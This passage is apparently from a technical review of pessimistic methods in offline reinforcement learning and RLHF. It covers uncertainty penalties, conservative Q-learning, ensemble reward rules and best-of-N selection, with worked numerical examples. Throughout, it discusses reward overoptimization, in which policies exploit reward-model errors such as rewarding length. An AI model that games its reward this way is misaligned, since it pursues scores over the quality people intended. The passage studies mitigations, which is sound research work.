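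The halting reward doesn't have to be a large penalty. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same construction with a halting reward of zero. The effect of a zero depends on the other rewards, as it does when a developer gives zero to an unscored response. If a robot loses a point for every step until it reaches a goal 50 steps away, halting early with a reward of zero gives it a higher total than finishing the task.

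### Subtracting the model's uncertainty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replace the halting state with a gradual penalty. They train the policy in a learned model with the reward

r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a),

where u estimates the model's error for action a in state s. If u is never smaller than the true error, and λ is large enough, the penalised total is a lower bound on the real one. One choice that is large enough is γR/(1 − γ), which is 99 in the example above. An error of 1% in the predicted probabilities then costs 0.99 points, about as much as the largest reward for a step. In practice, Yu and colleagues compute u from the variance that the model predicts, which may be smaller than the true error, so the proof doesn't strictly cover the algorithm they ran.

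MOPO lets the policy take a few risky steps and return to familiar states. Suppose a familiar route earns 10 points and another earns 20 but includes one uncertain step with a penalty of 5. A policy trained with MOPO takes the second route, while one trained with MOReL learns to take the first, because MOReL halts at the uncertain step. MOPO is still in use. For example, *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines its penalty with PPO to train policies for real robots.

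Both methods assume in their theory that the rewards are known and that only the environment's behaviour is uncertain. The reverse is true when training a language model, where the result of adding a token is known but the quality of the finished response is uncertain. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a performance guarantee for a version of MOReL that also learns the rewards, so the approach doesn't depend on knowing them.

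### Lowering the values of actions absent from the data

Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) needs no model of the environment. In *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) start from a standard method that learns Q(s, a), the long-run value of action a in state s. They add a term to its loss:

α · (average Q over the policy's actions − average Q over the recorded actions).

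Minimising this term lowers the values of actions the policy favors and raises those of actions in the record. If the algorithm stores a separate value for every state and action, the result of an update is

Q(s, a) = usual estimate − α · (π(a | s)/π_rec(a | s) − 1),

where π_rec(a | s) is the action's share of the record in that state. Take α = 0.1. An action that makes up 1% of the record but that the policy would choose half the time loses 4.9 points. An action that the policy chooses as often as the record does is unchanged, and a recorded action that the policy never chooses gains 0.1.

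Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, CQL's estimate of the average value of the policy's actions is no higher than the true average, although its estimate for a single action may still be too high. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the amount by which CQL lowers the average depends on the chi-squared divergence between the policy and the recorded data. Huang and colleagues penalise the same divergence when training language models.

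CQL's penalty depends on an action's share of the data rather than on the number of times it was tried. In a million records of one state, an action with a 1% share has 10,000 trials, so its average reward is known precisely. CQL still lowers its value by as much as if it had appeared once in a hundred records. A developer can reduce the penalty weight α as data accumulate, but this weakens the penalty for every action, including those with few trials. For an action with no trials, the formula divides by zero. Kumar and colleagues exclude this case by assumption in their proofs, and in practice the penalty depends on how the neural network generalises.

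### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin and colleagues give the clearest account of why pessimism works. Their algorithm works backward from the last step. At each step it estimates every action's value from the dataset, subtracts an uncertainty penalty Γ(s, a), and chooses the action with the highest result. The penalty must be large enough that, with probability at least 1 − ξ, it is at least the size of the estimate's error for every state, action and step at once.

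With a single step, the proof takes one line. Let v be the true value of an action and v̂ its estimate. If the algorithm chooses a, then for any other action c,

v(a) ≥ v̂(a) − Γ(a) ≥ v̂(c) − Γ(c) ≥ v(c) − 2Γ(c).

The outer inequalities hold because Γ covers the errors, and the middle one holds because the algorithm chose a. So the policy loses at most 2Γ(c) compared with c, however many overrated actions there are. In the first example, with Γ set to two standard errors, it loses at most 0.4 compared with A, provided the bounds hold for all the actions together. But with 20 untested actions, penalties of two standard errors let a bad one through about 20% of the time, compared with 1.4% for penalties of three standard errors.

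Over many steps, the loss is at most twice the sum of Γ along the optimal policy's path, so the record has to cover that path but can cover everything else badly. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) contrasts this with guarantees for non-pessimistic methods, which require the record to cover every policy the algorithm might consider. If the record covers the optimal path well, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of recorded runs. Jin and colleagues also prove that, when rewards and transitions are linear in known features, no method has a much better worst case.

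In that linear setting, Γ has the same form as the Bayesian linear head's uncertainty, multiplied by a constant. The theorem's constant is far too large to use. With a 4,096-number representation, one step, 100,000 examples and ξ = 5%, it is about 20,000, ignoring a further unspecified factor. A typical training example would then get a penalty of about 4,000, although rewards lie between 0 and 1. The theorem supports the form of the penalty, but developers have to choose its size by experiment.

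### From rewards to comparisons

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) extend this theory to reward models. They treat a prompt as the state and a response as the action, and assume the true score is a weighted sum of known features. They construct a case in which fitting the Bradley–Terry model in the usual way leads to a bad policy, no matter how many comparisons people make.

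The example has four actions and two features that matter. The first feature lowers an action's quality by 1, and the second raises it by 0.1. Action 1 has both features, action 2 only the first, action 3 neither, and action 4 only the second, so action 4 is best. People compare actions 1 and 2 many times, compare 2 and 3 once, and never see action 4.

Actions 2 and 3 are compared only once, and there is a 27% chance that the labeller prefers action 2, the worse one. If so, the fitted model gives the first feature the largest positive weight that the method allows, about 1.36, and the policy chooses action 1, losing one point compared with action 4. More comparisons of actions 1 and 2 improve the estimate of the second feature's weight but not the first's. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss stays above 0.1 for any number of comparisons, and with a lot of data it is about 0.27.

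Their pessimistic method uses a lower bound on each action's score relative to some reference action. The table shows the unlucky case with 10,000 comparisons of actions 1 and 2, assuming these comparisons give the second feature exactly the right weight. The lower bounds subtract twice the uncertainty.

| Action | True quality | Fitted score | Lower bound relative to action 3 | Lower bound relative to action 2 |
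|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.9 | 1.46 | −0.54 | 0.08 |
| 2 | −1.0 | 1.36 | −0.64 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3.36 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.08 | −3.26 |

Zhu and colleagues use action 3 as the reference, and the pessimistic method then selects action 4 even though nobody has judged it. Action 4 differs from action 3 only in the second feature, which the data measure well. Coverage here depends on features, so a new response can be well covered if it combines familiar features.

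With action 2 as the reference, however, pessimism chooses action 1. It would do so even if the labeller had judged actions 2 and 3 correctly, in which case the ordinary method would have found action 4. Pessimism therefore loses a full point every time with this reference, while the ordinary method loses one 27% of the time. The data contain almost no information about how actions 1 and 2 compare with actions 3 and 4, so a pessimistic policy stays within the pair that includes the reference.

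This doesn't contradict the theorem, whose bound grows when the data contain little information about the gap between the best action and the reference. But Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference, and in their example that is action 2. For a language model, a better choice is a response that people consider acceptable, such as a typical one from a good reference policy.

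The theory also assumes that training fits only the last layer of the reward model. When the score isn't linear in the parameters, Zhu and colleagues' error bound includes a term that doesn't go to zero as the data grow. For neural networks, they recommend approximations such as CQL, or a penalty that keeps the policy close to the original policy.

### When a KL penalty is enough

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a policy trained with a KL penalty may need no further pessimism. When scores lie between 0 and 1, the penalty keeps any response's probability from growing by more than a factor of exp(1/β), which limits how far the policy can exploit an error in the scores. Wu and colleagues prove that a policy trained on the fitted scores, with no pessimistic adjustment, comes within ε of the best achievable objective with a number of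 comparisons proportional to 1/ε, the same rate as earlier pessimistic methods.

The number of comparisons needed also includes the factor (6/β) · exp(2/β + 1). This is about 1,800 when β = 0.5 and 79 billion when β = 0.1, so the guarantee is useful only with a strong KL penalty. The guarantee also requires the comparisons to include every response that the reference policy might produce. The four-action example fails this condition because action 4 never appears in the comparisons. If the reference policy gave the four actions equal probability and β were 0.5, training on the fitted scores in the table would put 94% of the probability on actions 1 and 2. The simulations of Wu and colleagues don't test the offline result, since they collect new comparisons during training and compare plain estimates with optimistic ones.

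### Good behaviour outside the data

A pessimistic guarantee compares the trained policy with policies that the data cover. If a new kind of proof has features that no comparison in the data tested, its uncertainty is large, and the policy can ignore it and still meet the guarantee, however good the proof is. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with online learning, where algorithms usually inflate uncertain estimates so that the agent tries those actions and collects data on them. Without new data, inflated estimates only make the policy choose actions that the existing data barely support.

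*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) shows how pessimism can keep a policy from trying an unfamiliar action. In its example, the dataset contains many trials of one action, which is rewarded half the time, and none of a second. The ensemble's uncertainty is about ten times as high for the second action, so a policy with a large enough uncertainty penalty always chooses the first. The paper compares this policy with one trained to do well on average across the ensemble's predictions, which can adjust its behaviour based on what happened earlier. That policy briefly tries the unseen action, then settles on whichever seems better.

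Suppose the policy has 100 turns and tries the unseen action for the first ten. If that action earns a reward 90% of the time, the policy averages about 0.90 per turn, compared with 0.50 for the pessimistic policy. If it earns a reward only 10% of the time, the average is 0.46. The trial loses little reward because the policy observes the rewards and can switch back. A language model usually gets no scores while people are using it, so this advantage doesn't directly apply. During training, though, people can judge unfamiliar responses, unless a pessimistic method such as BSPO has already made them too rare to find.

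### Too much conservatism

Conservative methods became well known in 2020 for their results on simulated robot tasks. Kidambi and colleagues reported that MOReL had the best results on 12 of 20 combinations of task and dataset, compared with five for the best earlier method. Kumar and colleagues reported that CQL often earned two to five times as much reward as earlier methods. Newer methods have since surpassed these results. On 12 standard datasets of simulated walking and running, Ni and colleagues list average scores of 61.6 for CQL, 70.3 for MOPO and 83.6 for the best recent method, which is also conservative.

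Ni and colleagues' own method, NEUBAY, trains a policy with memory against 100 learned models of the environment. It scored 80.1 with no uncertainty penalty. They also added penalties of different strengths, where a strength of 1 subtracts one point of reward from a step of average uncertainty.

| Tasks | No penalty | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running, 12 datasets | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
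| Walking and running with narrower data, 9 datasets | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Robot hand, 3 datasets | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Maze, 4 datasets | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

Strong penalties hurt everywhere, but the comparison is somewhat biased against them because Ni and colleagues tuned the other settings for each dataset without a penalty, then kept those settings when they added one. The averages also hide large differences between datasets. On one dataset of mediocre hopping behavior, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8.

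The quality and variety of the data explain part of this pattern. NEUBAY was among the best methods on five of 11 datasets with poor behaviour, five of seven with mediocre but fairly varied behaviour, and only three of 15 with mediocre behaviour and little variety. Dropping conservatism therefore seems most useful when the recorded behaviour is poor enough to leave room for improvement, or when the data are varied enough to support good guesses about what they don't cover.

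CQL shows a similar trade-off. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that raising α on a simulated task at first kept the policy closer to the recorded behaviour and improved its performance. Raising α further made the critic worse at telling actions apart, and performance could fall. The best α for keeping the policy near the data was not the best for the task. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* had earlier mixed expert behaviour with random actions and found that CQL did worse as the random share grew, probably because the expert's actions became rarer in the record and CQL penalised them more.

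NEUBAY still uses a detector much like MOReL's, which stops a simulated run when it reaches a step more uncertain than anything in the recorded data. But NEUBAY doesn't penalize the policy for this, and it replaces the missing rewards with the critic's estimate of future reward. Ni and colleagues tried stopping earlier, at the 99.9th, 99th and 90th percentiles of uncertainty in the recorded data. The average score on the 12 walking and running datasets fell from 80.1 to 69.6, 45.1 and 22.5, respectively. Stopping earlier made training rely more on the critic, whose estimates were much too high. A stricter detector can therefore make a policy worse if the value that replaces the missing rewards is less reliable than the predictions the detector discards.

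## Subtracting uncertainty from the reward model's score

Pessimistic training of a language model usually changes only the scores. The developer estimates how uncertain each score is, lowers the uncertain ones, and runs PPO or a similar method on the adjusted scores. Every response has a score, so the developer doesn't have to choose a value for responses the reward model abstains on. But a response with an uncertain score is treated as worse than the reward model's best estimate of it.

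### Minimum, variance and quantile

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested two penalties based on ensembles of reward models. The minimum rule gives a response the lowest of the members' scores. The variance rule gives it

r̄ − λu²,

where r̄ is the members' mean score, u is their standard deviation and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A third approach uses a low quantile, such as the value that the true score has only a 10% chance of falling below.

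If the uncertainty is normally distributed, the 10% quantile lies 1.28 standard deviations below the mean. The minimum of five ensemble members lies 1.16 standard deviations below the mean on average, and the minimum of twenty lies 1.87 below. The size of the ensemble therefore acts as a tunable setting, although Coste and colleagues count it as an advantage that the minimum has no setting to tune. Doubling every score quadruples the variance, so the variance rule's λ has to be halved to keep the penalty in proportion to the scores.

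All three rules go wrong if the members' scores have different offsets. Eisenstein and colleagues warn that minimums and medians are then meaningless. The two reward models that scored responses A to D at 1, 2, 3 and 6 and at 6, 7, 8 and 7 disagree only about D, apart from their offset. The minimum reproduces the first model's scores, with D three points ahead of C. The variance rule with λ = 0.1 is worse than averaging the scores without a penalty, because it widens D's lead over C from 1 point to 2.2. If the developer first subtracts each model's average score for the four responses, the minimum puts C and D level, and the variance rule cuts D's lead to 0.6.

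To show how large these offsets can be, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models in the same way and compared their RewardBench scores, which lie on a scale from 1 to 20. On reasoning prompts, the median variance of the preferred response's score was 4.44, but that of its lead over the rejected response was 0.01. On ordinary chat, the figures were 3.81 and 1.38. If the errors in the two scores were independent and equally large, the lead would have about twice the variance of a single score. Subtracting raw variance would therefore mostly penalize offsets, especially on reasoning.

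### One formula behind the rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the mean, the minimum and the variance rule from a single formula. They treat a response's score r as uncertain, with distribution p. For an ensemble, p makes every member's score equally likely. An imaginary adversary replaces p with another distribution Q to make the average score as low as possible, but pays for the change:

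r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) }.

The solution takes three steps:

1. Setting the derivative with respect to Q(r) to zero gives Q(r) = p(r) · exp(−r/β)/C, where C = E_p[exp(−r/β)] makes the probabilities sum to one.
2. It follows that log(Q/p) = −r/β − log C, so the payment β · KL(Q ‖ p) equals −E_Q[r] − β · log C.
3. Adding E_Q[r] cancels the first term and leaves

r̃ = −β · log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

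Expanding this in powers of 1/β gives

r̃ = r̄ − u²/(2β) + κ/(6β²) − …,

where κ is the third central moment, which is negative when p has a long tail of low scores. As β grows, only the mean remains. Stopping after the second term gives the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β), which is exact if p is normal. As β shrinks, the lowest scores dominate the average. If m of the K members give the lowest score, r̃ approaches that score plus β · log(K/m), and then the minimum itself.

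Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response 3 and the other two score it 0. The mean is 2.4, the minimum is 0 and the variance is 1.6.

| β | Full formula | Variance rule, λ = 1/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 1.43 | 1.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | −0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −5.60 |

At β = 1, the variance rule gives a slightly too high score because it doesn't account for the tail of low scores. At β = 0.25, it gives −0.8, which is lower than any member's score, so no weighted average of the members' scores could produce it. Using a low quantile instead gives 0 for any quantile below 20% and 3 for any above it, regardless of β. For distributions with heavy tails, where the formula becomes unstable, Hahami and colleagues suggest a smoother alternative, the average of the worst outcomes. Here, the average of the worst 40% is 1.5.

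They still recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles, because a few members are not enough to estimate the higher terms well. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71% with five members. A developer who follows this advice should at least keep the penalised score from falling below the lowest score given by any member.

The recommended strength, λ = 1/(2β), is harder to defend. Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the adversary and for the policy's KL penalty, which they describe as a simplification. With a KL coefficient of 0.01, the formula gives λ = 50, but Coste and colleagues trained with that coefficient and got good results with λ = 0.1. The formula is useful for showing what each rule assumes, but Hahami and colleagues trained no policies, so they provide no evidence that it gives a good setting for λ.

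If p is accurate and the aim is the highest average quality minus the KL penalty, the best score is the mean, whatever β is. The formula therefore doesn't show that a developer should be pessimistic without a further reason, such as distrust of p or a special dislike of bad outcomes. Hahami and colleagues also derive a version with the signs reversed, β · log E_p[exp(r/β)], which raises uncertain scores. For a normal distribution, it adds u²/(2β) to the mean instead of subtracting it.

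### Penalising an ensemble's disagreement

Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human judges. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the reward models had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five members, which differed only in the starting values of the output layer and the order of the data. In some experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

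The first experiment used the ensembles to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses. Compared with single reward models, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Much of this gain came from averaging, since the plain mean also did well. But with noisy labels, using the mean led to overoptimization, while using the minimum or variance rules did not.

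With PPO, neither rule prevented overoptimization on its own, but both did when combined with a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which greatly reduced quality. Coste and colleagues also found that, with noisy labels, the variance within the ensemble grew about 2.5 times during training when the policy maximised the mean, but only about 20% under the variance rule with λ = 0.1. The variance penalty therefore kept the policy among responses that the ensemble's members scored similarly.

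Using the minimum score worked well for Coste and colleagues, but Eisenstein and colleagues found it worse than the mean, the median, and the mean minus one standard deviation. Hahami and colleagues say such failures occur because the minimum discards every score except the lowest.

### Penalising the policy as a whole

Subtracting a separate penalty from each response's score treats every score as an overestimate, even when they can't all be overestimates. Suppose a reward model's scores are uncertain because it's unclear whether people prefer formal or casual answers, and the policy writes each kind half the time. If the model overrates formal answers, it underrates casual ones, so the errors cancel in the policy's average score. Separate penalties would still lower the scores of both kinds, and therefore the average.

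The method in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, called AdvPO, avoids this by looking for the single set of output weights that is worst for the whole policy. With z as the reward model's last-layer vector, the two penalties are

- for each response: b · √(zᵀM⁻¹z), averaged over responses
- for the whole policy: b · √(gᵀM⁻¹g), where g is the policy's average z minus the average z of some reference responses.

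M summarises the vectors in the training comparisons, and b sets the size of the plausible error. Leaving the reference responses aside, the second penalty never exceeds the first, because the average length of several vectors is at least the length of their average. In the example, if the two kinds of answer have z = (0, 3) and (0, −3), and M is the identity matrix, the first penalty is 3b and the second is zero.

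This also changes which responses are penalized. AdvPO lowers a response's score by b · zᵀM⁻¹g/√(gᵀM⁻¹g), which depends on whether the response lies in the direction the policy has already drifted. An unfamiliar response in another direction may lose nothing, and one in the opposite direction gains. The distance penalty of Miao and colleagues instead pulls every response toward the starting model's average response. However, AdvPO's M adds up individual responses' vectors rather than the differences between paired ones, so, like InfoRM's covariance, it overstates the evidence about features that paired responses share.

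In an experiment with a 13-billion-parameter gold model, AdvPO prevented the overoptimization that occurred with plain PPO. The paper then trained 7-billion-parameter policies on real human preferences and used GPT-4 and human labellers to compare their responses in pairs. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that the first method won and lost.

| Method | Opponent | Assistant conversations | Reddit summaries |
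|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on each response | PPO | 33.5 / 27.0 | 50 / 30 |
| AdvPO | PPO | 31.0 / 20.0 | 75 / 18 |
| AdvPO | PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 25.0 | 55 / 39 |
| AdvPO | Penalty on each response | 36.0 / 24.5 | 67 / 30 |
| AdvPO | AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 / 30.5 | 74 / 17 |

AdvPO beat the per-response penalty even though both used the same uncertainty estimate. But AdvPO also had reference responses, and the last row shows how much these mattered for summaries, where their quality was high. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of AdvPO's advantage came from milder pessimism and how much from good references.

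### Learning the uncertainty from comparisons

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents PURM, a single reward model that outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response's score. Training fits PURM to ordinary comparisons by averaging the Bradley–Terry probability over both responses' score distributions. A smaller s raises the probability of the observed label when the model ranks the pair correctly, and a larger s raises it when the model ranks the pair wrongly. The model therefore learns to give wide distributions to the kinds of response it often misjudges.

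Sun and colleagues don't penalise s directly. They measure how much a response's distribution overlaps with those of other recent responses. For two responses, the overlap is

√(2s₁s₂/(s₁² + s₂²)) · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)²/(4(s₁² + s₂²))).

The uncertainty of a response is its average overlap, a number between 0 and 1, and the penalty is ten times the uncertainty. This uncertainty was higher on mathematics, law, Chinese and Japanese than on ordinary chat, while the disagreement within a five-member ensemble was about the same on all of them. The uncertainty also rose as the researchers randomly flipped more of the training labels, up to half, so the penalty lowers the scores of responses that people dispute as well as unfamiliar ones.

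A serious weakness of the overlap penalty is that it can make a confident mistake more attractive. Suppose half the other responses have a mean of −3 and half a mean of 3, all with s = 1. A response with a mean of 0 has an average overlap of 0.32 if s = 1 and 0.62 if s = 3, so the overlap rises with uncertainty, as intended. But a response with a mean of 6 and s = 1 has an average overlap of only 0.16, because few other responses score that high. The penalty would increase its lead over the response with a mean of 0 and s = 1 by 1.6 points, even if the high score is a mistake.

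PURM nevertheless did best in the paper's training experiment. Sun and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with PPO against 8-billion-parameter reward models and had GPT-4o-mini compare the policy's answers with GPT-4o's.

| Reward | Highest win rate | Training step at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Single ordinary reward model | 49.1% | 640 |
| Ensemble mean | 47.0% | 896 |
| Ensemble variance rule | 47.8% | 896 |
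| Ensemble minimum | 50.3% | 896 |
| PURM with penalty | 54.7% | 960 |

Here the minimum did slightly better than the other ensemble rules. All three delayed the decline but didn't improve the peak much. For PURM, multiplying the overlap by 50 instead of 10 stopped the policy from exploring and learning a stable strategy.

### Training a pessimistic reward model

Another option is to put the pessimism into the reward model itself. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start with an ordinary reward model and repeat the following steps:

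1. Sample 64 responses to a prompt and pick the one the current reward model scores highest.
2. Lower that response's score relative to a typical response from the reference policy.
3. At the same time, keep fitting the human comparisons.

A response keeps a high score only if lowering it would make the model fit the comparisons worse. The method needs no separate measure of uncertainty. Xu and colleagues prove that using the finished model to pick the best of n responses is competitive with using any other reward model, provided that the comparisons cover the responses that other model would pick. The guarantee doesn't extend to a good response that no comparison supports, and step 2 will tend to lower its score.

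They trained 1-billion-parameter policies to summarise Reddit posts and had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model compare the summaries with human ones.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

The pessimistic reward model prevented the collapse that occurred when the ordinary one was used without a KL penalty. Its summaries were about as good as the standard method's (40.8% and 40.2%). On a second task, writing positive film reviews, the researchers could measure success exactly. The pessimistic model reached 98.3%, compared with 91.8% for PPO with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty.

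The KL column shows that the policy in the last row moved about twelve times as far from the reference policy as the one in the first row, yet its summaries were just as good. Adding a KL penalty to the pessimistic reward model reduced performance by almost five points. Pessimism therefore does not have to keep a policy near familiar behaviour. A policy can change a great deal without exploiting its reward model if the errors it would be most likely to exploit have already been removed.

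### Choosing the best of N responses

A developer can also apply a penalty without training the policy, by sampling N responses and returning the one with the highest penalised score. As this selection gets stronger, true quality can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start, according to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025). A penalty has an obvious use when quality rises and then falls, but reducing N can also help.

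In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured this on reasoning problems, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the policy. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of the policy's typical answers to school mathematics problems. The network's prediction error is large on unusual answers, and they subtracted that error from the reward model's score. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

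| Problems | Score alone | Penalty alone | Score minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 79.3% / 71.5% | 81.3% / 80.3% | 82.6% / 81.1% |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 11.5% / 8.5% | 13.6% / 11.9% | 12.3% / 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard, varied reasoning | 17.3% / 1.7% | 22.9% / 22.1% | 18.5% / 11.0% |

On school mathematics, the penalty raised accuracy at N = 512 by 9.6 points. Choosing the best N for the unpenalised score would have gained 7.8 points, but finding that N requires problems with known answers. On the two harder sets, the best method ignored the reward model's score and returned the most ordinary answer. This is evidence of a poor reward model, and on BigBench-Hard at large N, using its score was worse than not using it.

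The penalty probably works partly by lowering the scores of badly formatted answers. In one of the paper's examples, it moved a long, wrong answer without the required final line from first place among 1,000 to 996th. In another, it moved a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th place to first. Choosing the most ordinary answer is sensible when ordinary answers tend to be right, but on a problem the policy usually gets wrong, it will tend to pass over the rare correct answer.

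A more accurate prediction network can make the penalty less effective. The larger networks halved the prediction error on typical answers but led to slightly lower accuracy at N = 512 (78.4% to 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for the smaller ones). Yu and colleagues explain that the larger networks also predicted unusual answers well, so the prediction error no longer clearly distinguished them from typical ones.

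Training with an uncertainty penalty makes a penalized novel answer rarer with every update. Using the same penalty to select among N responses leaves the policy unchanged, so a novel answer that loses once is just as likely to appear the next time.

### Which way a penalty pushes

When two responses have the same mean score, all of these rules except AdvPO and PURM's overlap lower the score of the more uncertain one further. They are designed to push the policy away from novelty. A five-member ensemble scored one response at 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0 and another at 4, 0, 3, −1 and 4. With β = 0.5 and equal reference probabilities, the optimal policy would favor the first response by the following odds.

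| Rule | First response | Second response | Odds in favor of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1 to 1 |
| Variance rule, λ = 0.1 | 2.00 | 1.45 | 3 to 1 |
| Formula of Hahami and colleagues | 2.00 | −0.26 | 91 to 1 |
| Minimum | 1.90 | −1.00 | 330 to 1 |
| Variance rule, λ = 1/(2β) = 1 | 2.00 | −3.50 | 59,000 to 1 |

The usual reason to accept this push is that training selects for overestimated scores. In the earlier example of noisy scores, quality has a variance of 1, and the error has a standard deviation of 0.5 on familiar responses and 2 on unfamiliar ones. Subtracting 0.8 of the error's standard deviation happens to give exactly the right correction for both kinds of response when the score is 2. The table shows the same penalty at other scores.

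| Raw score | Familiar: expected quality | Familiar: penalised score | Unfamiliar: expected quality | Unfamiliar: penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | −1.6 |
| −2 | −1.6 | −2.4 | −0.4 | −3.6 |

The penalty is too weak for the highest scores and too strong for ordinary ones. At a raw score of 0, familiar and unfamiliar responses have the same expected quality, but the penalty puts the unfamiliar one 1.2 points lower, which divides its odds by 11 when β = 0.5. At −2, the unfamiliar response has the higher expected quality, but the penalty ranks it lower. The right correction for noise shrinks an uncertain score toward the average, lowering it if it is high and raising it if it is low. A penalty is a fair substitute only among high-scoring responses, as in best-of-N selection, where the others would not be selected.

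Banerjee and colleagues tested a method that comes close to shrinking. They define risk as the probability that the trained policy is worse than the reference policy, and prove that for small policy changes the safest direction depends on the covariance of the errors in the scores. If the errors are independent, each response's advantage becomes

(r − c)/u²,

where c is the group's average score, weighted by 1/u². Take responses A to D with scores 1, 2, 3 and 6, and suppose the variance is 1 for the first three and 9 for D. Then c is 2.14, and the advantages are −1.14, −0.14, +0.86 and +0.43, so C gets the most reinforcement. The variance rule with λ = 0.1 would lower D only to 5.1 and leave it far ahead. Dividing by the variance is a form of down-weighting with a weighted baseline, so it weakens the push on an uncertain response in either direction.

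Two policies were trained with PPO against an ensemble of twenty reward models with 1 billion parameters each, and risk was measured with a separate model trained on human preferences. The columns show how far the policy could move from the reference policy.

| Policy and method | Limit 0.5 | Limit 2 | Limit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, plain score | 15.5% | 20.2% | 37.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B, variance rule, λ = 0.1 | 15.7% | 20.3% | 37.2% |
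| Pythia-1.4B, divided by variance | 14.8% | 18.7% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, plain score | 27.7% | 47.2% | 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, variance rule, λ = 0.1 | 26.7% | 46.2% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, divided by variance | 7.0% | 5.8% | 4.7% |

Subtracting a variance penalty made almost no difference, while dividing by the variance greatly reduced the risk for the larger policy. A stronger penalty might have done more, but in simulations with 50 possible responses, λ = 1 raised the risk from 16% to 29%. These results suggest that weighting is safer than subtracting. They don't show which method gives the highest average quality, because a policy that improves only a little every time can also have a low risk. The method also ignores correlations between the errors on different responses, even though the same paper found that offsets make these correlations large.

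None of these experiments directly measures how much variety a penalty removes. The closest evidence is that disagreement stayed nearly constant under the variance rule in Coste and colleagues' experiment, and that the policy failed to explore when Sun and colleagues set their penalty too high. The first result shows that the policy avoided disputed responses, but not how many of them were good. To find out, a developer could have people judge a sample of the responses whose advantage the penalty turns from positive to negative. If many of them are good, the penalty is too strong.

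A penalty makes the most sense when a bad response would do serious harm, the reference policy already produces good responses, and nobody can label the uncertain ones. It is a poor choice when the developer hopes to find better answers than any in the training data, because those answers are among the uncertain responses. Using the neutral value or a lower weight protects against overrated responses without penalizing uncertainty itself.

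### Errors made with confidence

A penalty can correct only errors that come with high uncertainty. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that averaging can't remove a bias shared by all of an ensemble's members, and subtracting disagreement can't remove it either, because the shared bias produces none. The three reward models that learned to reward length predicted gains of 4.5, 5 and 5.5 points for an overlong response. If the true gain is zero, the minimum still gives the response 4.5 points, and the variance rule with λ = 1 gives it 4.75.

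A penalty can even steer the policy toward such errors. Suppose two responses are equally worthless and both have a mean score of 5. The overlong one has a variance of 0.25, and the other has a variance of 5.5 because the ensemble members disagree about it. Without a penalty, the policy would write them equally often. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, it would write the overlong one about 36,000 times as often. Ensemble disagreement would stay low throughout, so only human labels on confidently scored responses would reveal the problem.

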